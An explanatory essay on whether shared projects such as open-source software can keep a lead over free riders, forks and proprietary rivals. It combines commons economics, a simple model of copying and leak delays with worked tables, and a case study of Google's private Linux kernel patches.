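# Can a shared project stay ahead of those who take from it and leave?

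## What counts as a commons, a defector and a lead

A commons is a resource that many people share and usually maintain together. The word long referred to the pasture, woods and fields that a village community held jointly. Around 1995, as the internet spread, scholars began to use it for knowledge too. It now covers open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read, change and pass on), Wikipedia, the published scientific literature and AI models that anyone can download.

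Shared projects of this kind are easy to take from. A company can improve a free program in private and return nothing, and a group of contributors can leave with a complete copy. Others never join, and build a closed product for the same users. Some projects that give their work away have stayed ahead of such rivals for decades, though it is not obvious why. Whether we should expect this depends partly on what "ahead" means and partly on how software differs from a common pasture.

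### Grass and software

*The Tragedy of the Commons*, a 1968 essay by the biologist Garrett Hardin, argues that herders who share a pasture will overgraze it. Suppose there are ten herders. An extra cow brings its owner 100 in milk, but the grass it eats costs the group 150. The owner bears only a tenth of that cost, 15, and so gains 85. Every herder makes the same calculation and adds cows, and the field turns to mud. Hardin saw two solutions, private ownership and government control.

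Fieldwork suggests that Hardin's story does not hold in general. In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, Hess and Ostrom (2007) point out that his herders hardly talk to each other, consider only their immediate gain and graze a field with no rules of entry. Real communities, from Nepalese irrigators to the users of Californian groundwater, have often drawn boundaries, made rules and settled their own disputes.

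The overgrazing story fails sooner for knowledge, because using knowledge doesn't deplete it. Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can easily keep people out. A doughnut is both, and a sunset is neither. An irrigation system is rival but hard to exclude people from. A journal subscription is excludable but not rival. Useful knowledge, like a sunset, is neither. Any number of physicists can use Einstein's theory of relativity without leaving less of it for others.

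Eric Raymond, an open-source developer and widely read commentator on the movement, argues in *The Inverse Commons* that software avoids half of Hardin's tragedy. Hardin's commons suffers from too much grazing and too little investment in new pasture. Using software doesn't deplete it and may even improve it, since some users send in fixes: "the grass grows taller when it's grazed upon". The remaining danger is that too few people contribute.

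A repair that would take one programmer two days and save a thousand users an hour each may never get written if the programmer also saves only an hour. *Open Source Software* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2006) gives a simple model of this. Carrying out an idea costs a developer *c* and brings in *v* × *f*(*n*), where *v* is the idea's value to that developer and *f*(*n*) rises, up to a ceiling, with the number of contributions *n*. The developer goes ahead only if *v* × *f*(*n*) exceeds *c*. One more contribution also benefits everyone else, for a total gain of [*f*(*n*) − *f*(*n* − 1)] times the sum of all participants' *v*, but no developer considers that total when deciding whether to contribute.

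Hess and Ostrom (2005), in *A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons*, describe an online archive of research on commons, run by Ostrom's institute, to which scholars in the field could send their papers. After five years it held 1,035 documents, and its own staff and various conference organisers had deposited most of them. Scholars who study shared resources were, it seems, no quicker than other people to contribute to one. Hess and Ostrom regard the scholars who ought to deposit their work and don't as the free riders. In their view, an outsider who downloads a paper is not free riding, and makes the archive more valuable by using it.

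Raymond argues that people contribute mostly because it is convenient. A programmer who needs a bug fixed by Friday cannot wait for a stranger to do it. Once the fix exists, there is hardly any way to sell it, because a buyer cannot judge a small patch without seeing it, and keeping it private means fitting it by hand into every new release. So the programmer may as well share it. As evidence that this works, Raymond pointed to the fast-growing number of new open-source releases. That count shows that the pool grew, but not that it grew as much as its users would have liked, and Raymond concedes that some work goes undone where nobody pays for it. The shortfall does not get worse as the audience grows, because even a million silent users place almost no burden on a software project.

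The law professor Yochai Benkler gave this way of working its usual name, peer production. In the projects that Benkler (2002) describes in *Coase’s Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, participants picked their own tasks, for varied reasons, rather than being guided mainly by managers, as in a firm, or by prices, as in a market. For example, tens of thousands of people mapped craters on Mars in five-minute stints, a job that would normally fall to full-time scientists with doctorates. Benkler argues that this method makes better use of information, because people know their own skills and free evenings better than any manager could, and no contract has to spell them out. Benkler (2017) notes a limit in passing in *Law, Innovation and Collaboration in Networked Economy and Society*. Cheap communication moved a good deal of innovation out of companies, but work that needed large,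 concentrated capital stayed inside them.

### Open gates and closed ones

Much of the trouble in Hardin's field arose because it was open to anyone. When no one has the right to exclude others, people have little reason to conserve or invest. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, distinguish this arrangement from common property, in which a defined group may exclude outsiders. The same distinction applies to knowledge. An open-access commons is one that anyone may use, whether or not they contribute. A members-only commons admits only those who accept a duty, usually to share their own improvements. Copyleft licences fall between the two, because they let anyone use a work provided that the versions they distribute carry the same freedoms.

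A shared pasture almost has to keep outsiders out. Clear boundaries come first on Ostrom's list of features that long-lived commons tend to have, and *Open Access and Information Commons* (2020) observes that her school and the older economic theory of clubs both depend on excluding non-members. Hess and Ostrom leave open whether lessons from small, homogeneous communities apply to something as sprawling as knowledge.

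There is good reason for doubt, because knowledge does not wear out with use. Restricting access to it gives outsiders a reason to join, but also shuts out people who might have had the next good idea. Maurer and Scotchmer show when this loss is large. If an improvement will occur to one person at random, and only after that person has seen the existing code, the owner cannot know in advance whom to admit. Opening the code to everyone solves this problem. If a handful of known organisations produce nearly all the advances, restricting access does much less harm.

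### Free riders, forks and rivals

A defector is a party that uses a commons, or could join it, but keeps its improvements to itself, breaks away or competes. The word describes a party's position and isn't a criticism, as most defectors break no rules. A website where home cooks post recipes and correct each other's would be an example of a commons.

A restaurant that cooks from the site, works out a better dough and tells nobody is a free rider, because it takes from the commons and gives nothing back. Somebody who only cooks dinner from the site has no improvement to withhold, and so is not a defector. Makers of phones and DVD players have been in the restaurant's position with Linux, the open-source operating system that many of them build into their devices. Maurer and Scotchmer cite a 2005 survey of that industry, in which about half the firms took at least some part in sharing, even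 though loopholes in the licence allowed them to keep some of their code secret.

Next, a group of cooks falls out with the site's editors, copies every recipe to a new site and continues there. The new site is a fork, a copy that develops separately from the original. The two sites share a history and now compete for the same cooks.

Suppose a publisher hires chefs and sells its own recipe app by subscription. The app is a proprietary rival, a product whose owner controls who may use it and how it works. It may take nothing from the commons. On the early web, Yahoo's directory of websites competed with one built by volunteers, about forty thousand of whom chose and sorted the entries. Benkler judged the volunteers' directory more efficient.

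The two sides of a split can disagree about which of them defected. Suppose the company that hosts the recipe site puts it behind a paywall, and the cooks leave with a copy. The company has lost its contributors to a fork, but the cooks would say that the company left and that the commons is now at the new address. The cooks have reason to worry about losing access. Hess and Ostrom recall that after the attacks of September 2001, a vast amount of government information that had been free online disappeared from the web.

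The cooks can only do this if they have the right to take the recipes with them. Ownership is a bundle of separate rights, and Hess and Ostrom list the right to take material out separately from the right to decide who gets in. If a licence lets everybody copy the recipes, an owner who locks the cooks out keeps little more than the building. So a fork can save a commons, and the possibility of one may restrain an owner who is tempted to close it. A useful way to tell which side has defected is to check which one still shares on the old terms.

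### Ahead in what, and for how long

A project can be ahead in capability, meaning that it works better, or in adoption, meaning that more people use it. Projects often have one lead without the other. A lead in capability can be measured in ideas or in time. The lead in ideas is how many more useful advances the leader has. The lead in time is how long the trailing side would need to reach the leader's present level, which is the lead in ideas divided by the trailing side's pace.

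Here is an invented example, a shared photo editor against a commercial one.

| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Useful advances in the shared editor | 60 | 132 |
| Useful advances in the commercial editor | 48 | 108 |
| Commercial editor's pace, advances per month | 3 | 8 |
| Shared editor's lead in ideas | 12 | 24 |
| Shared editor's lead in time | 4 months | 3 months |
| Users, shared against commercial | 1 million against 9 million | 1 million against 9 million |

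Throughout the year, the shared editor is the better program but has far fewer users. Its lead in ideas doubles over that time, while its lead in time shrinks by a quarter because the company has sped up. Whether the commons is winning or losing therefore depends on which row of the table is used to measure it.

This arithmetic is simplified, because it treats all advances as equally useful and assumes that the company works alone. It also compares only totals, so it misses that each side may know things the other doesn't. A free rider that could absorb everything in the commons at once would have all of the commons' advances plus its own, so it could never trail in ideas. Any capability lead over a free rider therefore depends on a delay before it can absorb the commons' advances.

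Adoption is also hard to measure, because a free product has no sales figures. Benkler reports that Greenstein and Nagle estimated the value of Apache, an open-source program that delivers web pages, by counting each copy in use at the price of the nearest commercial substitute. They found that Apache might equal anywhere from 1.3% to 8.7% of the capital stock of packaged software, whereas counting purchases would have put the figure near zero.

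A lasting lead can be defined in several ways. Nobody can observe that a lead lasts forever, only that it has not ended yet. A more modest standard is that it lasts for one product generation. If Benkler was right about the web directories, the volunteers' directory was better than Yahoo's while people still needed directories. Search engines then made both pointless, and Yahoo closed its directory in 2014 and the volunteers' directory closed in 2017. A lead may also only need to last long enough for some purpose. For example, a fix for a security flaw has to reach users before attackers exploit the flaw, and after that it hardly matters who was first. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a margin of capability large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. A brief lead at the right moment could then matter more than decades of leading before it.

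### Does something else pay for the commons?

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Illusion of the Commons* (2010) that sharing without property depends on reputation. People contribute because others will notice if they don't. Reputation doesn't deter a stranger who takes once and disappears. It also becomes less effective as the group grows, as the stakes and the cost of each advance rise, and as members differ more in what they can contribute. Barnett therefore expects pure sharing to survive where innovation is small and cheap. Where a commons seems to support large, expensive innovation, Barnett expects to find a "sharing core" inside a "property perimeter". Innovators exchange knowledge in the core, and someone at the perimeter sells something that outsiders cannot simply take. Barnett's three case studies are medieval craft guilds,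 academic research and open-source software. Admirers of the commons often cite the last two to support the opposite conclusion.

Software provides a fair amount of support for this. Maurer and Scotchmer, who are more friendly to open source, likewise conclude that contributors cannot profit from the code itself. They must either have motives unrelated to money or earn it from something alongside the code, such as hardware, technical support or consulting. In one survey they cite, 86% of the people who contributed for work reasons were paid for at least part of what they did, and paid contributors put in nearly twice as many hours as volunteers. But only a quarter of contributors in the survey were classed as driven mainly by needs at work. The rest contributed to learn and enjoy themselves, to make something for their own use outside work, or out of loyalty to the community. Benkler adds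 that the usual innovation statistics miss much of what unpaid people do because they count sales, patents and company spending.

Barnett also defines the perimeter very broadly, as any legal, technical or social device that restricts access to any part of what customers end up with. Charging for help with a free web server would count, even though the server's code remains open to all. There is good evidence that somebody usually has to earn a living from a business connected to a large commons. But the software record, as Barnett describes it, does not support the much stronger claim that access to the commons itself must be restricted.

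Even the weaker claim matters for how long a lead can last, because it implies that the commons depends on how a related business fares. A firm that sells computers can afford to give away improvements to the software that runs on them. It has less reason to do so if its competitors sell nearly the same computers, and Maurer and Scotchmer report that firms are less inclined to join open projects when they compete closely with the other participants. It has even less reason if customers start paying for the software instead of the computer. The commons could then lose its largest contributor even if nothing has gone wrong in the project itself.

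## A simple model of how a lead lasts or disappears

### The free rider's advantage

Suppose that money is no problem, and that everyone who contributes to a commons goes on contributing. A free rider still seems to be in a position that nobody can beat. The argument takes three lines:

1. A defector can copy everything in an open-access commons.
2. It keeps its own additions to itself.
3. So it holds everything the commons holds, and more.

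If ten thousand more cooks join the recipe site, the restaurant that cooks from it gets their recipes too, and its secret dough recipe still keeps it ahead. If this is right, how many people contribute to a commons, and how talented they are, doesn't affect whether it leads.

The argument leaves out the time it takes to copy. The restaurant can't use a new recipe until somebody has noticed it, tried it a few times and taught it to the kitchen. Bostrom (2016) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that copying an idea and putting it to work takes time and effort, so its originator can have something like a monopoly for a while even if others are free to use it. Bostrom was explaining why a company might publish its research and still profit from it, but a commons gets the same head start.

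Secrets don't last forever either, because guests ask questions and cooks change jobs. Who is ahead therefore depends on how long the restaurant takes to learn from the site, how long the secret of the dough takes to reach the site, and how much each side invents in the meantime.

### Two delays

We can state this exactly with a small model, which we made up for illustration, along with its numbers, rather than taking it from the literature. The commons produces *c* useful ideas a year and the defector produces *d*. The defector needs *L* years (the copying delay) to find, understand and use what the commons has produced. The commons needs *T* years (the leak delay) to obtain or rediscover what the defector has kept secret.

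After *t* years, once both delays have passed, each side has all of its own ideas and the older ideas of the other side:

- The commons has *ct* + *d*(*t* − *T*).
- The defector has *dt* + *c*(*t* − *L*).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the commons' lead in ideas, *cL* − *dT*. Here *cL* is the number of ideas the defector has yet to absorb, and *dT* is the number of secrets yet to come out. Older ideas cancel because both sides already have them.

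The lead in time is this lead in ideas divided by the number of ideas the trailing side gains each year. Every idea eventually reaches both sides, so each side gains *c* + *d* ideas a year, whichever is behind. The commons' lead in time is therefore (*cL* − *dT*) / (*c* + *d*).

Suppose the commons produces 100 ideas a year, the defector produces 20, and a secret lasts one year. A minus sign means the commons is behind.

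| Copying delay | Ideas only the commons has | Ideas only the defector has | Commons' lead in ideas | Commons' lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | −20 | −2 months |
| 0.1 years (5 weeks) | 10 | 20 | −10 | −1 month |
| 0.2 years (10 weeks) | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 years (3 months) | 25 | 20 | 5 | 15 days |
| 1 year | 100 | 20 | 80 | 8 months |

With instant copying, the lead is −*dT*, which can never be positive. The free rider is then right that no commons can lead a defector that keeps secrets. In this example, though, the defector is only two months ahead, and five-sixths of its progress came from the commons.

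If both sides are equally secretive, *L* equals *T* and the lead is (*c* − *d*)*T*, so whichever side produces more is ahead. Between these two extremes, the commons leads if *L*/*T* is greater than *d*/*c*. For example, a commons that produces five times as much as the defector can stay ahead even if its ideas spread nearly five times as fast as the defector's secrets.

But even if a million people joined the commons in the fourth row, its lead in time would approach but never exceed three months, because the defector gets every idea within that time. To get further ahead, the commons would have to make its ideas harder to copy.

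The last row shows a members-only commons, which keeps its ideas from outsiders. They must then wait for leaks, just as the commons does, and its lead jumps from 15 days to eight months. The table assumes that nobody leaves when the commons closes, which is optimistic. But even if its output fell by three-quarters, to 25 ideas a year, the commons would still be 5 ideas ahead, as it was when it was open. The two sides together would produce 45 ideas a year instead of 120. So a commons can protect its lead with a policy that leaves everyone, including its own members, with far fewer ideas.

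A rival that ignores the commons does worse than a free rider, because it has only its own *dt* ideas and its deficit grows every year. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar prediction for AI in a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, arguing that loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share improvements.

### How long do secrets last?

One year is a reasonable estimate of how long an ordinary industrial secret lasts. The economist Edwin Mansfield, using data from 100 American firms, found that the details of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop one within 12 to 18 months.

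The range around such averages is wide. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes some technical secrets in AI as having a "shelf life" of only weeks, while others might stay valuable for years. A secret can lose its value when something better replaces it or another group discovers it independently. Even important secrets can be easy to leak, since the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is compact enough to be given away in an overheard phone call.

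Copying delays also vary, because someone can know an idea without being able to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen recipe for training an AI model is of little use to a thief who lacks the compute, data and engineers to carry it out.

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, returned to secrecy in a public debate in 2011. Hanson argued that firms in every industry try to keep secrets and fail, so teams seldom get far ahead of each other. Yudkowsky replied that anyone willing to spend a bit more money can keep secrets, and gave the US National Security Agency as an example. Hanson asked why, in that case, ordinary firms don't do so. Neither argument establishes the value of *T* for a particular defector. *T* could easily differ by a factor of ten between an intelligence agency and a restaurant. If *T* were ten years, the defector in the fourth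 row would be 175 ideas ahead instead of 5 behind.

Hanson also observed that a team with thirty secrets may have only a small advantage, because the other teams have thirty secrets of their own. The model represents this by subtracting *dT* from *cL*, so a company can have many secrets and still be behind.

### When ideas build on ideas

Both sides in the model work at a steady pace, but ideas usually help people find further ideas. A toy model from the debate about AI races includes this effect. Each project makes discoveries at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use, and it chooses whether to publish or hoard each discovery. The advantage of secrecy then seems to compound, because the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to use and so adds to its hoard fastest.

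The model's inventor first concluded that a leading project could pull away from the world this way, but later retracted the argument because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two savings accounts with the same deposit and interest rate are opened a year apart, the difference in money grows every year, yet the younger account reaches each balance exactly one year after the older one. Similarly, if every project hoards everything, the leader's lead in ideas keeps growing while its lead in time stays the same.

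The leader does worse if most discoveries are public. Like the shared photo editor's, its lead can then grow in ideas while shrinking in time. Twenty secrets put the leader two months ahead when the projects behind it gain 120 ideas a year, but only six days ahead when they gain 1,200. As general progress speeds up, the leader therefore needs more and more secrets just to stay two months ahead.

Compounding also changes the contest between the commons and the free rider less than one might expect. After ten years, each knows more than a thousand ideas, nearly all the same, so a lead of 5 ideas makes the commons less than half a percent faster.

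But will the stock of secrets stay fixed? If research becomes ten times faster and a secret still takes a year to leak, the defector hides 200 ideas at a time instead of 20, and its secrets are worth as many months as before. I think this is the real crux of the retraction, in the sense that everything depends on which delays shrink along with the pace of research. -- 

Leaks depend on people who talk, change jobs or spy, so faster research won't necessarily speed up leaks. Copying is largely technical work, which AI might speed up a great deal. If research and copying both become ten times faster and leaks do not, the commons that led by 15 days trails by 175 ideas, or about seven and a half weeks.

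### Ideas are not all alike

The model has so far assumed that all ideas are equally valuable, which is far from true in AI, at least. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which techniques had made the training of language models more efficient. They trained small models with and without particular techniques and extrapolated the differences to the much larger models of 2023. The switch to the transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data together accounted for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the other techniques they tested each reduced the compute needed by less than half. The exact share is uncertain because the extrapolation starts from very small models.

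A lead is less predictable when some ideas matter much more than others. Suppose that only one discovery in a long while really matters, and that it is equally likely to be any of the 120 that the two sides make in a year. Five times out of six the commons finds it, and the defector catches up three months later. Otherwise the defector finds it and keeps it to itself for a year. The commons still leads by 15 days on average, but at any given time it is usually three months ahead and occasionally a year behind. If a year is long enough to do lasting harm, a lead on average is not much reassurance.

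This was a large part of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson held that innovation consists overwhelmingly of small gains, which spread between teams and even out. Yudkowsky expected a few very large insights to come first, followed by the small gains. Hanson agreed that one team is more likely to get ahead if a single idea is all that matters. Gundlach and colleagues found many small improvements and two that outweighed the rest, which partly supports both views.

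The gains from different ideas also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the techniques they had tested, training became 7.9 times as efficient, but multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. So a side that is 20 ideas ahead may have a smaller lead in capability than one would expect from the count.

Duplicated work also distorts the count. The defector can see what the commons has published and work on something else, while contributors to the commons may spend months reinventing the defector's secrets or duplicating each other's work. Yudkowsky said in the debate that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers but not twice as much progress. If so, a commons might need far more than five times the defector's staff to produce five times as many ideas.

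Finally, capability depends on compute as well as ideas. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between 2022 and early 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on a broad test came from compute, from progress shared across the field, and from its developer's own methods. For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. The compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress was worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Among small, efficient models, shared and private methods mattered much more, and about equally. A commons could therefore be ahead in ideas and still have the weaker model because it cannot afford enough compute.

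### Who keeps contributing?

The model treats *c* and *d* as given, but each contributor decides whether to share. *Cumulative innovation, open source, and distance to frontier* (Balletta and Tesoriere, 2020) models this decision for firms whose research must pass through many stages before anyone can sell the result. A firm that patents an intermediate stage drives the others out and has the market to itself, but it finishes the research alone and pays for it over a longer period. If it instead releases the stage under a copyleft licence, the others help finish the work sooner, and the firms share the market.

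In this model, firms do better by sharing when research is expensive, when their efforts complement each other, and when the finish is still far away. If the research has only one stage, patenting is always better. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic model of AI companies, similarly finds that a firm with a large quality lead over the open alternatives tends to keep its model closed, while one that is only slightly better may gain by releasing it.

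Both results hurt a commons, because the contributors with the most to offer have the strongest reason to leave. In the delay model, a departure also reduces the lead in two ways. Suppose a contributor who produces 20 ideas a year leaves the commons in the fourth row of the table and joins the defector. The commons now produces 80 ideas a year and the defector 40. The commons has 5 fewer ideas that the defector has yet to copy, and the defector has 20 more that it keeps secret, so a lead of 5 becomes a deficit of 20.

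If the same contributor leaves to work alone, the commons merely ties with each of the two defectors. The defectors hide their work from each other as well as from the commons, so neither can use the other's work to gain on the commons. A commons can survive more defectors if they don't cooperate with each other.

Balletta and Tesoriere also find cases in which everyone would gain from sharing but nobody does any research. In a narrow range of circumstances, the cause is free riding, because one firm's decision to share makes it more tempting for the other to take the result and patent the next step. More often, each firm would start if it expected the other to, but neither starts. They suggest that a public subsidy for open research could solve this second problem.

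### When a project needs every idea

In the delay model, a side with 95 ideas is nearly as well off as a side with 100. In some projects, a small gap matters much more. If a machine needs five inventions to work at all, a team with only four of them can't build a working one.

Bostrom models this situation in a footnote, though he calls the model too simple to be realistic. It assumes that building advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and that each researcher finds any particular one at a rate of *r* per year. The chance that a group of *n* researchers has found a given idea after *y* years is 1 − e^(−*rny*). The group needs all *k* ideas, so its chance of success is (1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*.

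Suppose *r* is 1 and the project needs five ideas. After a year, one researcher working alone has a 63% chance of having found any given idea, but only a 10% chance of having found all five. Three researchers who share their findings only with each other have a 95% chance for each idea and a 77% chance for all five. Tripling the number of researchers therefore makes success about 7.7 times as likely.

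The trio's advantage grows with the number of ideas the project needs. With one idea, the trio is 1.5 times as likely to succeed. With twenty, it is about 3,500 times as likely, although its own chance of success falls to 36%. Bostrom therefore expects a completely closed race to favour large groups out of proportion to their size, unless the solution is very simple.

When everyone publishes, this extra advantage disappears, because no group has to find all five ideas itself. The winner is whoever adds the last idea to the shared stock, and a group's chance of doing that is roughly proportional to its size. The trio would therefore beat the lone researcher three times out of four.

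The same assumptions allow a calculation that is not in Bostrom's footnote. If both sides keep everything secret, the lone researcher finishes before the trio about 7% of the time. If both publish, the lone researcher adds the last idea 25% of the time. If the trio publishes while the lone researcher copies everything immediately and reveals nothing, the lone researcher finishes first about half the time and ties with the trio the other half. An open commons therefore loses more than its advantage of size to a perfect free rider.

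Any delay in copying turns those ties into wins for the trio. As the delay grows, the lone researcher's share of wins also falls, down to the 7% expected without any copying.

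## Why taking from a commons is not the same as keeping up with it

In the delay model, an open commons can stay ahead of a free rider only because copying takes time. In most of the examples, the delay was three months, which was a guess. Downloading a program takes minutes, so nearly all of the delay must come from understanding the new version and making it work with what the free rider has already built.

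### Research as the price of reading

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that research spending builds a firm's ability to use other people's discoveries as well as producing its own. They define absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use, and they think it depends mostly on what the firm already knows. Prior knowledge also helps individuals learn. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

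A free rider that saves money by doing no research should therefore get slower at copying. In a fast-moving field it might lose the ability altogether, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. A firm that has stopped investing can no longer tell which new results are important, so it sees no reason to start again, and catching up gets more expensive as the field advances.

Absorptive capacity is hard to observe, so Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea indirectly. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to absorb. They combined research spending data from 1,719 business units in American manufacturing from 1975 to 1977 with a survey that asked research managers to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant various sciences were to their industry. They counted basic science as hard to absorb, because nobody has tailored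 it to a firm's needs, and applied science as easier. Research spending was higher by about 0.19% of sales for each extra point of relevance given to a basic science, and lower by 0.08% of sales for each extra point given to an applied one.

This fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler one, that industries close to basic science do more research because they have more to discover. Computer science was the exception among the applied sciences and looked more like a basic one. Cohen and Levinthal suggest this was because computer science was moving so fast, and a firm needs a larger staff to keep up with a fast-moving field.

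They also point out that a firm's own research makes no difference where outside knowledge takes no expertise to absorb. Somebody who runs an unmodified copy of Linux on a web server is close to this case, and can have each new version about as soon as anyone. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 567 organisations by the Linux Foundation, an industry body that supports Linux and many other open projects, in which 68% used open-source components unmodified. The copying delay is longer for those who want to build something better on top of the product than for those who only want to use it, and only the builders could overtake the commons.

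### Do contributors get more out of it?

The economist Frank Nagle tested whether companies that help write free software get more out of using it. *Learning by Contributing* (Nagle, 2018) found that contributing firms got up to 100% more productive value from open-source software than firms that only used it. The sample came from a set of more than 1,500 American companies with records of the technology they used from 2000 to 2009, according to Nagle's article *Capturing Value From Free Digital Goods* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Nagle matched some of these companies to the Linux Foundation's data on who had contributed code to Linux.

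The 100% refers to the gain from using free software, not to overall productivity. If a certain amount of free software raised a free rider's output by 1%, the same amount would raise a contributor's by at most 2%. Nagle attributes the difference to feedback. A company that submits code to Linux gets comments from people who know that part of the system far better than its own staff do, and those comments teach its programmers how to use the rest of it.

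Good engineers could explain why companies that contribute to Linux also use it well. A company with a strong technical team is more likely to do both, even if contributing teaches the team nothing. To address this, Nagle compared contributors with similar firms that did not contribute, and followed the same firms over time, which removes differences between them that never change. Neither method can rule out that a company hired a group of Linux experts one year, who then both started contributing and improved its systems.

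The gains came mainly from writing code, and much less from approving code that others had written, which favours learning as the explanation. The people who approve code tend to be the most experienced, so if talent explained everything, their employers should have gained at least as much. Nagle argues that the approvers had less left to learn. On balance, contributing probably teaches something, but I would treat 100% as an upper limit on how much.

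Nagle (2019), in *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity*, found that using free software raised productivity only in firms that already had the capabilities to complement it.

All this hinders a calculating defector less than it seems to. A firm must contribute something to learn by contributing, but it can share routine repairs, collect the feedback and keep its best work private.

### What a private change costs

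Keeping changes to the shared code private creates more work. Raymond points out that an unshared fix must be fitted by hand into every new release; this work can occupy whole departments.

Suppose a company adds ten lines to the part of Linux that sends data over a network, so that its most urgent messages go first. It doesn't share the new lines. A year later it wants the newest version of Linux, with its ten lines included.

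1. Its tools try to insert the lines in the old place. If the developers of the shared version (known as "upstream") have rewritten the surrounding code, this fails, and an engineer has to do it by hand.
2. The engineer must find out why upstream rewrote the code, and often what the ten lines were for, since their author may not have looked at them for a year.
3. Lines that fit without any trouble can still be wrong, because some other function they rely on now behaves differently. So the company has to test the whole system again on its own workload.
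4. If a test fails, any upstream change of the past year could be responsible, alone or in combination with a private one. The usual method is to try the version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one, and to keep halving. With ten thousand changes this takes about fourteen tries, and the engineer may have to re-fit the private lines for each of them.

The next year, the company repeats all this work. If it had contributed the ten lines to Linux, the upstream developer who rewrote that code would normally have had to keep them working.

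Google has done this on a large scale. It runs its data centres on a private version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which divides the machine's processor time and memory among programs. *KS2009* (Corbet, 2009) summarises a talk about this kernel that Mike Waychison, a Google engineer, gave to Linux developers. About 30 engineers worked on the kernel, which then carried 1,208 private patches (sets of changes) and almost 300,000 added lines. About every 17 months they moved their changes to a current version of Linux, then faced "a long struggle to make everything work again". In between, they tended to forget what they had added until it broke.

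At the time of the talk, Google was preparing to replace a kernel based on a September 2006 version of Linux, so it was getting many improvements about three years late. It had gotten some sooner by copying them one at a time into its old version, and Waychison estimated that about a quarter of the patches were such copies. When Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, asked whether the patches were still private because Google was embarrassed by them, because they were secret, or because of its internal processes, the answer was "yes".

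The commons lost something too. One developer in the audience had been working on a memory feature much like one Google had already built, and would have liked to see Google's code.

Google planned to do better by updating every three months, but by 2021 it had around 9,000 patches and was updating about every two years, as Edge (2021) reported in *Moving Google toward the mainline* from a talk by two of its engineers. They said each update took so long that the engineers had little time left to offer patches to Linux, so the next update had more patches to move and took even longer. New features were also hard to contribute to Linux, because Google had tested them only on a kernel up to two years old.

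Google responded with Project Icebreaker, a second kernel that closely follows each major release of Linux and keeps every private feature in a separate bundle, ready to offer upstream. At the time of the talk, it was about one release behind, closer than Google had ever been. Linux had accepted about 30 of the 9,000 patches, so Google no longer needed to carry them. Google was not yet really running Icebreaker in production.

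The delay model treats the copying delay and the number of secrets as unrelated. Google's experience suggests that they are linked in software, because every private patch makes the next version of the commons slower to absorb. A defector with more secrets therefore also has more of the commons still to copy. It can avoid much of this delay by keeping its secrets in a separate program that runs on top of the shared one. For example, Google could keep its search engine secret without making Linux updates any harder.

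More recent figures suggest that private patches still take ordinary companies a lot of work. In *ROI for Open Source Software Contribution*, the full report on the Linux Foundation's survey, Boysel and Lawson (2026) found that 45% of organisations kept private forks. These organisations averaged 86 forks and spent about 60 hours on each per release, or 5,160 hours in all. For organisations with fewer than 250 employees, the total was 147 hours. The hours are respondents' own estimates, and both the foundation and the survey's sponsors want companies to contribute more, so I trust the finding that the burden is large and grows with company size more than the exact number.

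### What only participants know

Some of what developers know about a project is tacit, meaning they have never written it down. The published code shows the design they chose, but it may not show the earlier designs they tried or the parts they plan to replace. *Open Sourcing as a Profit-Maximizing Strategy for Downstream Firms*, a paper on companies that jointly design what they would otherwise buy, argues that contributors gain more from a free design than free riders do, because this knowledge helps them understand it better and they can shape it to suit themselves.

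In the Linux Foundation's survey, contributors reported an average of at least two months' notice of important changes, which is most of a three-month copying delay. Two-thirds also said that maintainers responded faster to their bug reports and security problems once they began contributing to the project.

Contributors can also earn a reputation. In *Democratizing Innovation*, von Hippel (2005) reviews why people give their inventions away and notes that good public code raises a programmer's standing among other programmers, and with it their value to employers. A company that copies code without contributing gives its staff no chance to earn that reputation. In the survey, 68% of respondents said that contributing made it easier to hire and keep good people.

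A free rider could keep up to some extent by hiring a few of the project's developers. Cohen and Levinthal expect this to be slow, because newcomers know the outside field but not the firm's own needs and routines. They cite research that found considerable delays before new technical staff were fully useful. But inside knowledge may be less exclusive than it seems. Von Hippel and a colleague asked people who answered difficult questions on a help forum for the Apache web server how many others could have done so. They found that 61% of the occasional helpers and 38% of the frequent ones thought that many could.

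### What the taker has instead

Google was years behind on parts of Linux and still did extremely well. It had a search engine, data centres and a vast number of users, which its rivals could not get by downloading the kernel.

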